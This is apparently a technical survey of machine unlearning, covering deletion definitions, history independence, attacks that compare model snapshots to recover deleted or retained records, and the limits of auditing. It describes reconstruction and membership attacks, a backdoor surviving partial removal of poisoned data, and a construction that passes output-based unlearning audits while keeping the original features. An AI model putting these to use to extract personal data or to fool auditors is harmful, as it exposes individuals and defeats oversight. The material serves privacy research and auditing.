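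Whether the model has forgotten the data is a separate question from whether the developer has deleted it. The weight is what it would have been if the owners of the 2 and the 8 had never taken part, so the model has nothing left to forget. But the second developer still has the 2 and the 8, which can affect the next model. If the owner of the 4 now leaves too, the honest developer has only the 6 left, so its weight becomes 6. If the second developer removes the 4 but still uses the 2 and the 8, its weight becomes (2 + 6 + 8) / 3, or about 5.33. An auditor who knows that only the 6 should remain can tell that something is wrong.

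Weights can therefore contradict a claim of deletion but cannot confirm it. The contradiction would be less clear with a neural network, because honest retraining can produce many different sets of weights, and the auditor would have to judge whether the observed set is too unlikely to be one of them.

### Two replies

In *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2023) disagree with Thudi and colleagues. They accept a definition that a developer can sometimes satisfy by doing nothing. They argue that if one person has almost no influence on a model, as with the noisy average, nobody needs to do anything to remove that influence.

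This reply is most convincing when the training algorithm limits everyone's influence in advance. But the 2 and the 8 each have considerable influence, and they happen to cancel out. If only the owner of the 8 leaves, the weight has to move to 4. A developer who ignores both requests ends up with the right model by luck, so an auditor should not accept doing nothing as an unlearning procedure.

One could also reply that the formal definitions already concern algorithms, since they compare distributions over many possible runs and a single file of weights has no distribution. The objection therefore applies mainly to heuristic methods whose developers measure how close one set of weights is to one retrained set. Thudi and colleagues answer that even the distributions can be identical if the developer is allowed to vary how training selects its data, but the formal definitions hold the training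 algorithm fixed.

Neither reply helps an auditor who has only the weights, because even if a definition is sound, the weights don't prove which algorithm produced them. The argument is therefore stronger as a claim about evidence than as a claim about definitions.

### History independence

Computer scientists had a similar problem with stored data long before they worked on unlearning. A data structure arranges information in memory, and the arrangement can reveal more than the information itself. In *Anti-persistence* (2001), Naor and Teague gave word processors that quietly keep old versions of a document as the most egregious example. Cohen and colleagues describe a less obvious one. Many hash tables, a common structure for looking things up, mark a deleted item's slot instead of clearing it. An inspector can then see that something was there and learn a number computed from it.

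A history-independent structure reveals its present contents but not the operations that led to them. An alphabetical list has this property because if someone adds a name and then removes it, the list is the same as before.

Naor and Teague defined weak and strong history independence. A structure is weakly history independent if any two series of operations that start from empty memory and end with the same contents produce the same distribution of memory arrangements. For strong history independence, this must also hold from every other starting arrangement, including one that an inspector has already seen. *Lower and Upper Bounds on Obtaining History Independence* (Buchbinder and Petrank, 2003) describes the inspector in the strong version as an intruder who may break in several times without being noticed. In deniable storage terms, the weak version protects against a single-snapshot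 adversary and the strong version against a multi-snapshot adversary.

Suppose a program keeps a club's membership list in random order and reshuffles it whenever someone joins or leaves. An inspector who sees the list once learns who the members are and nothing about the past. An inspector who sees it twice, with the same members both times, can also tell whether someone joined and left in between, because the order would almost certainly have changed if they had and would be the same if nobody had joined or left. The list is therefore weakly but not strongly history independent.

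To make the structure strongly history independent, the program must stop reshuffling it. Operations that cancel each other out must leave the arrangement exactly as it was, as doing nothing would, or a second inspection would reveal them. This leads to a canonical representation, in which each possible set of contents has only one arrangement in memory. *Characterizing History Independent Data Structures* (Hartline, Hong and colleagues, 2005) showed that strongly history-independent structures have canonical representations "for the most part". *History-Independent Concurrent Objects* (2024) states that the two properties are equivalent whenever some series of operations can lead from any contents to any other. The program may still make random choices at the beginning, as long as it keeps to them afterwards.

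Weak history independence is easier to achieve. According to *Practical Foundations of History Independence* (2015), it does not require canonical representations if the program uses random bits that the inspector cannot see and the inspector has limited computing power. Goodrich, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2016) point out in *Auditable Data Structures* that it also tends to be faster.

### A model as a data structure

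Cohen and colleagues connect this work to machine unlearning. They treat a model as a way of storing a dataset that people can add records to and remove records from. Technicalities aside, they say, a model is history independent if and only if it satisfies machine unlearning. The retrained reference corresponds to the present contents, and a model should reveal nothing beyond it.

Cohen and colleagues also compare the definitions of unlearning in earlier papers with a general version of history independence, and find that each is weaker in at least one way. Some definitions allow no additions after the first batch of data. Others cover the model that the developer publishes but not what it keeps internally. Nearly all assume that people choose their requests without seeing any of the models. The general version is itself a form of weak history independence, since the inspector sees the developer's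 internal state only once. They leave a version in which the inspector sees it several times to future work.

A developer who retrains from a fresh random start does much the same as the program that reshuffles the membership list. An inspector who sees only the new weights learns nothing about the deleted record. But suppose someone's record is added and then deleted between two inspections, and the developer retrains both times. The dataset is the same at both inspections, but the weights differ, and they would have stayed the same if the record had never been added. The inspector can therefore tell that something happened, though it could have been a routine update.

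To be strongly history independent, training would have to produce the same weights from the same dataset every time. The four-number model meets this requirement, and Cohen and colleagues note that some early unlearning methods do too, because they involve no randomness. Meeting it is much harder with a large neural network because, as Thudi and colleagues observe, the same training step can give slightly different results on different hardware even if the developer fixes every random choice.

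Strong history independence also protects less than someone who asks for deletion might expect, because it hides the operations between two inspections but not the contents at either one. If Alice is on the membership list at the first inspection and missing at the second, the inspector knows that she left, however carefully the program arranges the names. The four-number model has the same weakness, so the change from 5 to 4 reveals the 8. Deniable storage is harder to achieve because it must hide the contents as well.

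### Control and confidentiality

Whether this is a failure of deletion depends on what deletion is for. Cohen and colleagues distinguish two aims. Under deletion-as-confidentiality, their name for a definition by Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), everything that other people have seen, together with the data holder's internal state, must look as if Alice had never been involved. This strong requirement applies even if Alice never asks for deletion, because nobody else may ever learn that she took part. It therefore rules out a public bulletin board, where people post so that others can read what they write.

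Cohen and colleagues propose deletion-as-control. The data holder may use Alice's data freely until she asks for deletion. Afterwards, its internal state and future behaviour must not depend on her data, except where the data have already affected what other people did. If Bob copied Alice's post and published it under his own name, the data holder may keep his copy.

To test whether a data holder meets this standard, Cohen and colleagues imagine running its software twice. In the first run, Alice and everyone else send their messages, and Alice then asks for deletion. In the second, everyone else sends the same messages and Alice sends none. The data holder passes if its software's random choices could plausibly have led to the same final state in the second run. They call this a "plausible alternate explanation" for the state, and it is close to the plausible deniability of a hidden volume.

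The standard has the same weakness. One of their examples is a program that stores a string of random bits, flips some of them according to each message it receives, and ignores requests for deletion. The program meets the standard perfectly, because after Alice's message the string is just as random as before and could easily have arisen without her. This protects her from a single inspection, but someone who copied the string just before and just after her message could compare the copies and read the message.

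The two aims also lead to different conclusions about groups. Suppose a developer trains a differentially private model on many people's data, deletes the dataset, and then receives deletion requests from all of them. Under deletion-as-control, it can keep using the model, because each person alone had little influence on it. Under history independence, it must end up with a model no better than one trained on no data. Cohen and colleagues accept that their guarantee weakens as the group grows. They also say the guarantee should not protect a company from orders to give up models built on improperly obtained data, such as the order in the US Federal Trade Commission's 2021 settlement with Everalbum.

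A developer can satisfy one credible definition of deletion and fail another with the same weights, so an auditor has to decide which definition applies before inspecting anything.

### Requests that depend on earlier models

Ginart's definition assumes that people choose what to delete without regard to the trained model. In practice, the model's behaviour may be the reason they want their data deleted. If researchers show that a public model reveals information about members of a minority group, many members of that group may ask for deletion at once.

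Chourasia and Shah show that even perfect retraining can expose a deleted record when deletion requests depend on the earlier model. In their example, a model is the sum of its training data. The dataset is either −2, −1 and 2, which add up to −1, or −2, 1 and 2, which add up to 1. An adversary wants to know whether the middle record was −1 or 1. The adversary never sees this first model but knows how people will react to it: if the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number has it deleted, and otherwise everyone with a positive number does. Perfect retraining on the one remaining record gives a model of 2 in the first case and −2 in the second. The adversary can therefore tell from the new model what the middle record was, although it was deleted in both cases.

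Information about the deleted record survives in the choice of which other records were deleted. Chourasia and Shah use a similar construction to prove a general result about a definition of unlearning that Gupta and colleagues designed for requests that depend on earlier models. They describe an algorithm that meets this definition with ε and δ both zero. They then consider an adversary who can design how people respond to the models but never sees the earlier models or requests. With only one model from after the deletion, this adversary can identify a record deleted at step *i* with a probability of at least 1 − (1/2)^(*i*−3), which is over 99% at the tenth step.

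This is a worst case, since real people do not coordinate their requests to encode a secret. Still, it undermines the usual assumption that matching the retrained reference is enough to protect the deleted data. Matching the reference is not strictly necessary either. A developer who replaces the model with an untrained one has certainly removed everyone's data, as Chourasia and Shah point out, but fails the definition because the untrained model does not resemble a retrained one.

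### Small leaks that add up

Their next result concerns an adversary who sees many models, all from after the deletion. Some unlearning methods save time by keeping partial calculations between requests, and these can contain traces of deleted records. Chourasia and Shah prove that for every ε above zero there is an algorithm that satisfies certified unlearning at each release, yet eventually lets an observer identify the deleted record. This can happen even if the requests do not depend on the models.

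Each release can reveal a little and still meet its own guarantee. If one release can change an observer's odds by a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.11, fifty releases can together change them by a factor of e^5, or about 148. An auditor who checked any one of the fifty would find that it met the standard.

Chourasia and Shah propose a definition that deals with both problems. The developer must not keep any hidden state that deleted records could have affected. The new model must be close to some random model, rather than to the retrained reference, and that random model must not depend on the deleted record, even indirectly through other people's requests. Chourasia and Shah prove that this limits what an observer can learn from the whole series of models after the deletion.

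The definition is hard to meet unless the model also protects the privacy of people whose records remain. Chourasia and Shah show that if people can see *p* earlier releases before making their requests, the guarantee weakens from ε₁ to ε₁ + *p*ε₂. Here ε₁ measures how well the algorithm deletes data when requests do not depend on the models, and ε₂ measures the differential privacy of the remaining records. Both use Rényi divergence, a different measure of the distance between distributions, so the values are not directly comparable with those in the table above. With ε₁ = 0.1, ε₂ = 0.05 and ten visible releases, the total is 0.6. Chourasia and Shah also prove that some privacy for the remaining records is necessary, because otherwise the requests can carry information about the deleted record into later models.

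### Certifying a sequence of deletions

Suppose a developer has handled ten deletion requests. The tenth model is usually compared with a reference model trained from scratch without any of the ten forget sets. The reference moves further from the original data with every request, so the developer needs more noise or more computation to keep the unlearned model close to it.

In October 2026, Benarroch and colleagues published an alternative that compares the tenth model with the one that the same series of deletions would have produced if the tenth forget set had never been in the data. In the four-number model, suppose the developer deletes the 8 first and then the 2. The usual reference for the second deletion is a model trained on 4 and 6. Under the new approach, it is a model trained on 4, 6 and 8 that has then unlearned the 8. If the developer recalculates the average after each deletion,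 both references are 5. An approximate method may leave a trace of the 8, but the new reference contains that kind of trace too, so the developer does not have to account for it again when deleting the 2.

A test of the method used a simple classifier of handwritten digits and 100 requests, each to remove all of one writer's images. Each request took about a quarter of the computation of full retraining, and average accuracy was 87.4%, compared with 88.3% for full retraining. The proof covers models whose training error has a single lowest point and curves smoothly up from it, which excludes most neural networks.

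Each deleted group gets its own certificate, which remains valid when the developer processes later requests. The certificates do not provide a joint guarantee for all the deleted data. Besides the choice of model, they depend on four conditions: the requests do not depend on released models, the developer keeps no checkpoints or cached calculations that involve deleted records, it withdraws each old model, and the requests are independent of one another. Keeping no such checkpoints or calculations would be difficult for any organisation that has no procedure for deleting data from its back-ups.

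### One person, several certificates

Benarroch and colleagues tested what happens when the last condition fails. They deleted one user's records either in a single request or in 2, 4 or 8 consecutive requests, certifying each request as if it came from a different person. The user was an artificial worst case, with 16 copies of one wrongly labelled image. They ran the procedure 1,024 times with this user's data and 1,024 times without. An attacker who knew the algorithm and everyone else's records then inspected the final model's weights and tried to tell whether the run had included the user's data.

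The attacker's success was measured on a scale where zero means that the two kinds of run are indistinguishable, and the certified limit was about 0.30. With one request the attack reached 0.15, well within the limit. With 2, 4 and 8 requests it reached 0.36, 0.56 and 0.91, the last of which is 3.1 times the limit. The attack's AUC rose from 0.54 with one request to 0.74 with eight, while the certified limit corresponds to an AUC of at most about 0.58.

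The result for two requests is less certain than the others. The 95% interval for a single request ran from 0.06 to 0.24, and if the estimate for two requests is about as imprecise, 0.36 could be consistent with the certificate. The figures for four and eight requests are too high for imprecision to explain.

When the experiment was repeated with a real writer's images, the attack never got above 0.14, however many requests were used. Splitting a deletion therefore breaks the guarantee but does not necessarily expose a typical person. The risk is to unusual records, whose owners may have the most reason to ask for deletion. Access to the weights made no difference here, since an attack that used only the model's errors on the user's records achieved the same AUC.

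The attacker saw only the final model, so the attack did not require a second snapshot. Each of the eight certificates was valid under its own assumptions, and an auditor who checked them one at a time would have approved them all. An auditor therefore also needs to know which requests belong together.

If linked requests arrive at the same time, the developer can treat them as one. Otherwise it has to certify them jointly, which requires more noise. By the researchers' formula, the noise for a long series of linked requests of equal size approaches a limit of about 1.6 times the normal level with 51 correction steps per request, and more than ten times with five.

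Linked requests can also reveal who was in the data, independently of the model. Benarroch and colleagues treat the number and size of requests as public. If one person's presence in the data is certain to trigger a request from someone else, an observer who knows this can tell from the list of requests alone whether the first person was in the data. Joint certification addresses this by covering both people together, but the method also treats the developer's grouping of requests as public.

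## What the difference between two snapshots reveals about deleted data

In the four-number model, deleting the 8 lowers the average from 5 to 4. An observer who sees both averages can recover the 8 by subtracting the new total, 12, from the old total, 20. Neither average is enough alone, because many sets of four numbers average 5, and the later average was calculated without the 8.

The observer needs to know how many records there were. Without that count, someone who sees the average fall from 5 to 4 after one deletion can tell only that the deleted number was four more than the original count, so it could be 7 (three records), 8 (four) or 104 (a hundred). If several people leave together, the subtraction gives only the total of their numbers. For example, if the owners of the 6 and the 8 both leave, the average falls to 3, and the observer gets 4 × 5 − 2 × 3 = 14, which could also be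 the total of 1 and 13.

In *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022) use almost the same example, with sums instead of averages. They point out that a single sum may give everyone some privacy if the data are hard to guess. Once the model has released a second sum, the person who asked for deletion has none.

### The same subtraction in a larger model

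An average is a simple case of ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a model whose predictions are weighted sums. Each record has a list of features, φ, and a correct answer, t. The model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get the prediction φᵀW. Training chooses the weights W that minimize the sum of the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights.

The training data affect W only through two sums, and each record contributes one term to each sum. The developer can therefore delete a record by subtracting its terms and solving for the weights again, which gives exactly the model that retraining would. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, use a classical formula for the resulting change in the weights. For one deleted record, it is

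W′ − W = A′⁻¹ φ (φᵀW − t).

The bracket is the old model's error on the deleted record, its prediction minus the correct answer. A′ is one of the two sums, taken over the remaining records, plus the penalty. Multiplying by the inverse of A′ rescales the result. If the developer deletes several records at once, each adds one such term.

In the four-number model, every record has a single feature equal to 1 and there is no penalty, so A′ is the number of remaining records. Deleting the 8 changes the weight by ⅓ × (5 − 8) = −1. Deleting the 2 and the 8 together changes it by ½ × (3 − 3) = 0, because the two errors cancel.

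The formula shows why comparing snapshots can point to a particular person. The retained records set the scale of the change, but the features and the error come from the deleted record. Deleting a record that the old model predicted well tends to change the weights only slightly, just as removing someone whose number was 5 would not have moved the average. Deleting a record that resembles few others can change the weights a lot, because A′⁻¹ magnifies features that are rare in the remaining data.

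Neural networks have no exact formula of this kind, so researchers have to measure what they leak.

### Deleting images from 256 small models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues first measured the leak in ridge models, where they could be sure the deletion was exact. They trained 256 small image classifiers, each on 2,500 images from a pool of 5,000, and then deleted 250 random training images from each. So that there would be something to leak, they made the models overfit, fitting their own training images much more closely than new ones.

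A standard membership inference attack had an AUC of 0.813 on the old models. On the new models alone its AUC was 0.501, no better than guessing, and it did no better on models retrained from scratch. The deletion therefore met the definition of exact unlearning. But an attack that compared the old and new models' errors on each candidate image had an AUC of 0.953, higher than the attack on the old models alone.

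Smaller deletions were easier to detect:

| Images deleted at once | AUC with both models | Deleted images caught when 0.1% of the others raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9998 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 0.9974 | 61.5% |
| 50 | 0.987 | 27.8% |
| 250 | 0.953 | 10.7% |

AUC is the chance that a deleted image gets a higher score than one that was not deleted. With a single deletion, an AUC of 0.9998 means that on average only about one of the other 4,999 images in the pool outranks the deleted one. With 250 deletions, about 220 of the other 4,750 outrank a typical deleted image. An attacker who accepts the false alarm rate in the last column would flag about 27 of the 250 deleted images and 5 others. The attacker would miss most of the people who asked for deletion but could be fairly sure about those it flagged.

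Like TrueCrypt in the deniability game, these models withstand one snapshot but not two, although here the attacker's success is a matter of degree.

There are reasons to be careful with the headline AUC of 0.953. The overfitting was deliberate, and the attacker must already have the candidate images and their correct labels. The figure also comes from a second attempt, after a different way of comparing the two models reached only 0.79. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted at least 0.95 for that first comparison. Chance is unlikely to explain the later result, because its 95% interval runs from 0.952 to 0.954. But the two comparisons scored so differently that a failed attack is poor evidence that a pair of models is safe. With other image features and a dataset of 100 classes, the better comparison had an AUC between 0.89 and 0.98 for batches of 250.

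### Leaks from models that do not overfit

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had already reported this finding in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, which they describe as the first study of it. They trained classifiers, retrained each from scratch without one record, and gave the attacker only the probabilities that the two models assigned to each class. The attacker also had similar data on which to practise recognising deletions. The table gives some of their results. The gap is the difference in accuracy between training data and new data, so a large gap means heavy overfitting.

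| Data and model | Gap, in percentage points | AUC, old model only | AUC, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, decision tree | 1.9 | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Traffic accidents, decision tree | 2.1 | 0.501 | 0.929 |
| New York check-ins, logistic regression | 6.9 | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Income, neural network | 0.4 | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Handwritten digits, neural network | 0.3 | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| Small photographs, ResNet50 network | 38.3 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
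| Small photographs, DenseNet network | 46.5 | 0.630 | 0.881 |

In the first three rows, the old model leaked nothing that the attack could use, so the deletion created the risk. People whose records were deleted would have had more privacy if they had not requested deletion. Chen and colleagues suggest that decision trees are especially vulnerable because removing one record can visibly change how the tree branches.

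They conclude that the attack's success is relatively independent of overfitting. That fits the simpler models, but their neural networks look different. Across the six networks they tested, the AUC rises almost in step with the gap, from about 0.51 for those that generalised well to 0.88 for the one that overfitted most. So overfitting need not explain the large effect in the ridge experiment, but it may well be what matters for neural networks.

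An observer will often miss some versions of a model. Chen and colleagues report that their attack still works when the developer has produced intermediate models that the attacker never sees, when a group of people's records is deleted together, and when the developer adds new records at the same time. Judging by the arithmetic, missed versions should still make individual records harder to pick out. Suppose the 8 is deleted, then the 2, and the observer sees the four-number model only before and after both deletions. The weight is 5 each time, and the subtraction gives 4 × 5 − 2 × 5 = 10, the total of the two deleted numbers. In a ridge model, too, separate deletions between two snapshots have the same effect as one batch, so the table of batch sizes shows roughly how much a missed snapshot weakens the attack. At 250 deletions, the attack was weaker, but the records were far from fully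 protected.

### Which record, or what was in it

Gao and colleagues formally defined two kinds of leak. In deletion inference, the attacker has two records, knows that the developer deleted exactly one of them, and must identify which one. In deletion reconstruction, the attacker has no candidates and tries to recover all or part of the deleted record. Reconstruction is harder, and an attacker who can do it can also do deletion inference.

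Neither definition treats the fact of a deletion as secret. The researchers compare this to a document with blacked-out passages, where anyone can see that something is missing but not what it said. If a model changes only when someone's data is deleted, two different snapshots reveal that a deletion took place. A change is weaker evidence of deletion when the developer also makes routine updates.

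Their attacks rely on simple statistics, partly because they felt that Chen's trained classifiers worked well but gave little insight. The main idea is that a useful model usually fits its training data better than other data, so its fit to a record gets worse when the developer deletes that record. They assumed perfect retraining throughout.

An attacker can also reconstruct deleted data from some models. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each query the label of the most similar record it has stored. An attacker who queried such a classifier before and after a deletion could recover almost every feature of the deleted record when the data were random strings of bits. When the data were images of handwritten characters, the attacker obtained pictures that looked similar to the deleted ones. The attacker could also extract whole deleted sentences from very simple language models, which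 choose each word by looking only at the previous one or two. These models keep records, or counts of word sequences, in almost their original form, so they are closer to a database than a large neural network is.

Even a partial leak can do harm. If the dataset is not too large, deleting a record with a certain label makes the new model slightly less likely to give that label in general. An attacker who notices this learns the deleted person's label, which might be a diagnosis, without knowing anything else about them.

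### People who did not ask for deletion

Suppose the published value of a model is the median of its data instead of the average, using the lower of the two middle numbers when the count is even. For 2, 4 and 6, the published value is 4. If the owner of the 6 has it deleted, the published value becomes 2, which belongs to someone who never requested deletion.

In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) regard exposing the people whose data remains as worse than exposing the person whose data was deleted. Someone who asks for deletion can weigh the risk first, while the people who stay have no say.

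Because a median exposes somebody's number from the start, one could object that the deletion is not to blame. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this objection to their example and answer it with a theorem. They construct a task that a developer can carry out with differential privacy as long as the data stay fixed, so the first release reveals little about anyone. But if the developer retrains perfectly after each deletion, an attacker can reconstruct almost the entire dataset by controlling a few records, requesting their deletion one at a time and seeing the output after every step. The number of records the attacker needs grows with the dataset, but it can be made to grow arbitrarily slowly.

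The researchers built this task for the proof, so it provides little evidence of how often ordinary models leak this way. But it shows that matching the retrained reference does not rule out such leaks.

Their alternative is to require that deletions reveal nothing about the remaining records beyond what the first model and the deleted values already reveal. This does not protect the deleted records themselves. The average meets the requirement. Anyone who knows that four records averaged 5 and that the deleted one was 8 can calculate the new average, so the second snapshot reveals nothing more about the remaining 2, 4 and 6. The median does not meet it, because knowing the 4 and the deleted 6 is not enough to work out the 2.

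Comparing an ordinary image classifier before and after deletion can also leak information about the retained data. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests an attacker who has some of the training data deleted (5% in the main tests), queries the model before and after, and tries to tell which other images are in the training data. Guessing would be right half the time. For a ResNet18 network trained on small photographs, the attacker was right 93.9% of the time using both models, 84.2% using only the old one and 85.8% using only the new one. For images of house numbers, the attacker was right about 82% of the time with both models and 70% with either alone.

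Xue and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. When the developer retrains, the model's confidence hardly changes on images it has memorised but changes much more on images it has never seen. Their networks classified every training image correctly and about 81% to 93% of new ones, so they had memorised a lot. When the researchers stopped training after 10 passes through the data instead of 200, the attack's accuracy on house numbers fell to between 63% and 68%. The attack was also generally less accurate against approximate unlearning than against full retraining. Full retraining, the most thorough way to delete data, may therefore expose the people whose data remains more than approximate unlearning does.

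Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, describe an attack that uses both models' outputs to decide whether an image was in the forget set, the retain set or neither. On one image dataset, it was right 95.6% of the time when the developer unlearned by retraining shards. Testing each model separately for membership and combining the answers worked poorly. That approach ignores how the two models are related, much as the designers of an early storage scheme overlooked the relation between one update and the next.

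Retained images may also be easier to identify from the new model alone. Depending on the dataset, an existing attack recognised between 72% and 82% of retained images as training data before retraining, and between 83% and 91% afterwards. However, these percentages cover only images that were in the training data, so an attack that answered "training data" more often would also score higher. The increase does not by itself prove a greater risk.

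### Answers or weights

All these experiments on classifiers, including the one with ridge models, work from outputs. The attacker runs a candidate record through both models and compares the outputs. Someone with the weights can compute the same outputs and more, but the extra access may add little when the question is about a known record. The extra access made no difference in Benarroch and colleagues' attack on linked deletions.

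The amount of detail in the models' answers matters more. When the ridge models returned only the most likely class, comparing the old and new models gave an AUC of about 0.50 to 0.51 for the ten-class images and 0.54 for the 100-class images.

Outputs also complicate the advice to withdraw an old model when publishing a new one, because, as Chen and colleagues point out, an attacker can store the answers to its queries. Even a company that has never released weights and promptly deletes old checkpoints cannot take back answers that a user saved last year, and those answers serve as an earlier snapshot for the records the user asked about.

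Access to the weights matters more when the observer has no candidate record to test. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) describes one attack for each kind of access. A user who queried a language model before and after unlearning could confidently infer whether a particular text was among those deleted. An attacker with both sets of weights could reconstruct deleted texts, with more than 80% accuracy in the best cases. Reconstruction doesn't always require weights, though, since queries alone were enough to recover the deleted records from the nearest-neighbour classifier.

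### What changed in a language model

A language model has too many weights for anyone to read a list of changes. Most of them are in matrices, grids of weights that turn one list of numbers into another. Subtracting the old grid from the new one gives a grid of changes, ΔW, which can have millions of entries. Singular value decomposition rewrites this grid as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from the largest to the smallest:

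ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

When the layer's input points along a pattern's input direction, v, the change pushes the output along the pattern's output direction, u, with a strength set by σ. For example, suppose the changes to a small grid of weights are 2 and 4 in the first row and 1 and 2 in the second. All four weights have changed, but the second row is half of the first, so a single pattern accounts for all the changes. In the ridge formula, a deleted record's features multiplied by the old model's errors on it also form a single pattern, however many weights the deletion changes.

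Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, found that the largest patterns in the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's weights often correspond to behaviour learned in fine-tuning. They extracted 20 patterns from each of two matrices in every layer, then recorded how closely the fine-tuned model's internal activity lined up with each pattern during ordinary conversations. They could then flag any conversation in which the activity fell outside the normal range. The method requires no training data.

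They tried it on three published models that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget a topic:

| Model | What it was meant to forget | Conversations on the topic flagged | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHP | Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.8% |
| Zephyr-RMU | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 36.2% | 0.7% |
| Circuit Breaker | Harmful content | 95.4% | 0.9% |

This test only works if someone brings up the right topic. But the researchers also ran a large collection of everyday conversations through the models and examined those with the most extreme readings. For the first model, many of these were about Harry Potter. An observer with both sets of weights could therefore discover what a developer tried to erase without guessing it first, as long as the conversations include the subject. An auditor could be interested in the same signal.

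This is evidence that a topic can leak, not that a person can be identified. The three models were fine-tuned only to forget whole subjects, whereas the patterns from a routine update would also reflect everything else the developer had trained the model to do. The method also missed almost two-thirds of conversations about a topic that Zephyr-RMU had certainly been trained to forget, so an observer who finds nothing cannot conclude much.

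### Deleted text

The most serious risk to a person whose words were in the training data is that someone recovers those words. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, tested this with exact unlearning. They fine-tuned pretrained language models on a collection of texts, then fine-tuned the original pretrained models again without a tenth of those texts. The attacker knew the first half of each deleted text and tried to complete it. An attacker might realistically know a patient's name and date of birth, for example, and want the rest of the record. The table shows how often the attacker recovered the second half in full. MUSE, TOFU and WMDP are standard collections of text for testing unlearning.

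| Texts and model | New model only | Old model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE, Llama2-7b | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU, Llama2-7b | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP, Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP, Llama2-7b | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The deletion worked very well against someone who has only the new model. In every row, though, it made the deleted text easier to identify for someone who also kept the old model, because the difference between the two models' predictions helps separate that text from everything else the old model learned. The attack needs only the probabilities that the models give to each possible next word, so saved probabilities from the old model would be enough.

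Access to the second model more than doubled the attacker's success in two cases and increased it by about a seventh in another. Wu and colleagues found that it helped less when the old model had trained on the texts for longer. If a model has memorised a text thoroughly, an attacker can recover most of it without comparing the two models.

The "exact" unlearning in this experiment repeats only the fine-tuning. Both models start from the same pretrained weights, so they are more alike than two models trained from different random starts would be. Full retraining might make the comparison less revealing, but Chen and colleagues' classifiers still leaked information about deleted data after being retrained from scratch.

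*TRACE* (October 2026) removes the assumption that the attacker knows part of the text. Its attacker has both sets of weights but knows nothing about the deleted texts except roughly how many there were. The developer uses approximate unlearning, and the change in the weights gives some indication of which words the deleted texts contained. In tests on TOFU with five language models and six unlearning methods, the attack recovered between 61% and 96% of the deleted texts in full. Larger models did not protect the texts better. With the largest, which has 13 billion parameters, the attack recovered more than 92% of them whichever method the developer used.

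These percentages are much higher than those for exact unlearning, even though the attacker knows less about the texts. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but a likely reason for the gap is that approximate methods make small, targeted changes. Gradient ascent, for instance, computes its updates from the deleted texts, so little else contributes to the difference between the snapshots.

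*TRACE* attributes the risk to developers routinely keeping models from before and after unlearning so that they can audit the result or undo it. Anyone who obtains both models has the inputs the attack needs.

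## What an auditor can conclude from a single set of weights

If the developer destroys the old model, nobody can compare it with the new one. An auditor then has only one file of weights and the developer's account of how it produced them. This should be enough in principle, because exact and certified unlearning are both defined by comparing the model after deletion with a reference, not with the old model. But in practice it is much easier to show that data remain than that they are gone.

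### Data that remain and data that are gone

Suppose Alice asks a developer in Canada to remove her postcode from a language model. An auditor then prompts the new model with her name, and it outputs the right postcode. A Canadian postcode has three letters and three digits, which allows about 17.6 million combinations, too many for a lucky guess to be plausible. This one answer therefore shows that the model still contains the postcode. A correct blood type would be much weaker evidence, since a random guess among the eight types is right one time in eight.

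If the model gives the wrong postcode, the auditor has learned little, because another prompt or another way of reading the weights might have recovered the right one. To show that the postcode is gone, the auditor would have to rule out every method of recovering it, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

Statistical tests have the same limitation. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) describes a Google Research test for significant evidence that two sets of observations come from different distributions. A difference between an unlearned model and a retrained one is evidence against the developer, but finding no difference doesn't show that the unlearning worked, because the auditor may have too few observations.

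Even a successful recovery does not prove that the unlearning failed. Alice's postcode may also be in the retain set, for example in a relative's record, and a retrained model would then learn it too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give an example with backdoors. An attacker adds a hidden pattern to some training images and labels them falsely, so that the model later gives that label to any image with the pattern. In their tests, the defender had found only 10% of these poisoned images. Retraining without those images met the standard for exact unlearning, but the backdoor still worked 76% to 100% of the time because the other 90% were still in the training data.

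So the auditor has to know what a retrained model would do, which is hard to know without training one.

### Why outputs cannot prove forgetting

CNIL recommends checking generative models by querying them with selected prompts, which tests their outputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no score computed from a network's outputs can show that its hidden layers have forgotten something. Hidden layers are the steps between the input and the output, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called features. The last layer combines the final features into a score for each possible answer.

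The proof constructs a model that passes the test without forgetting anything:

1. Take the original model, which learned the deleted data, and any model that passes the output test, such as a retrained one.
2. Put the final features of both models side by side in one wider layer.
3. Let the retrained model's features determine the output as before, and give the original model's features a weight of zero.

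The combined model gives the same outputs as the retrained model for every input, so it gets the same result on any output test, including tests of accuracy, membership inference and distance from the retrained model's answers. But it also contains all the information in the original model's features, which someone with the weights can read.

An auditor with the weights might notice a large block of zeros, so this trick would be a poor way to cheat. The theorem also does not cover every kind of model. For example, enough outputs completely determine the weights of a ridge model whose features are fixed and known. But a developer can get the same effect more simply by making a classifier of handwritten digits "forget" the digit 3 by deleting its output for 3. The model will never answer "3" again, but its hidden layers will be unchanged.

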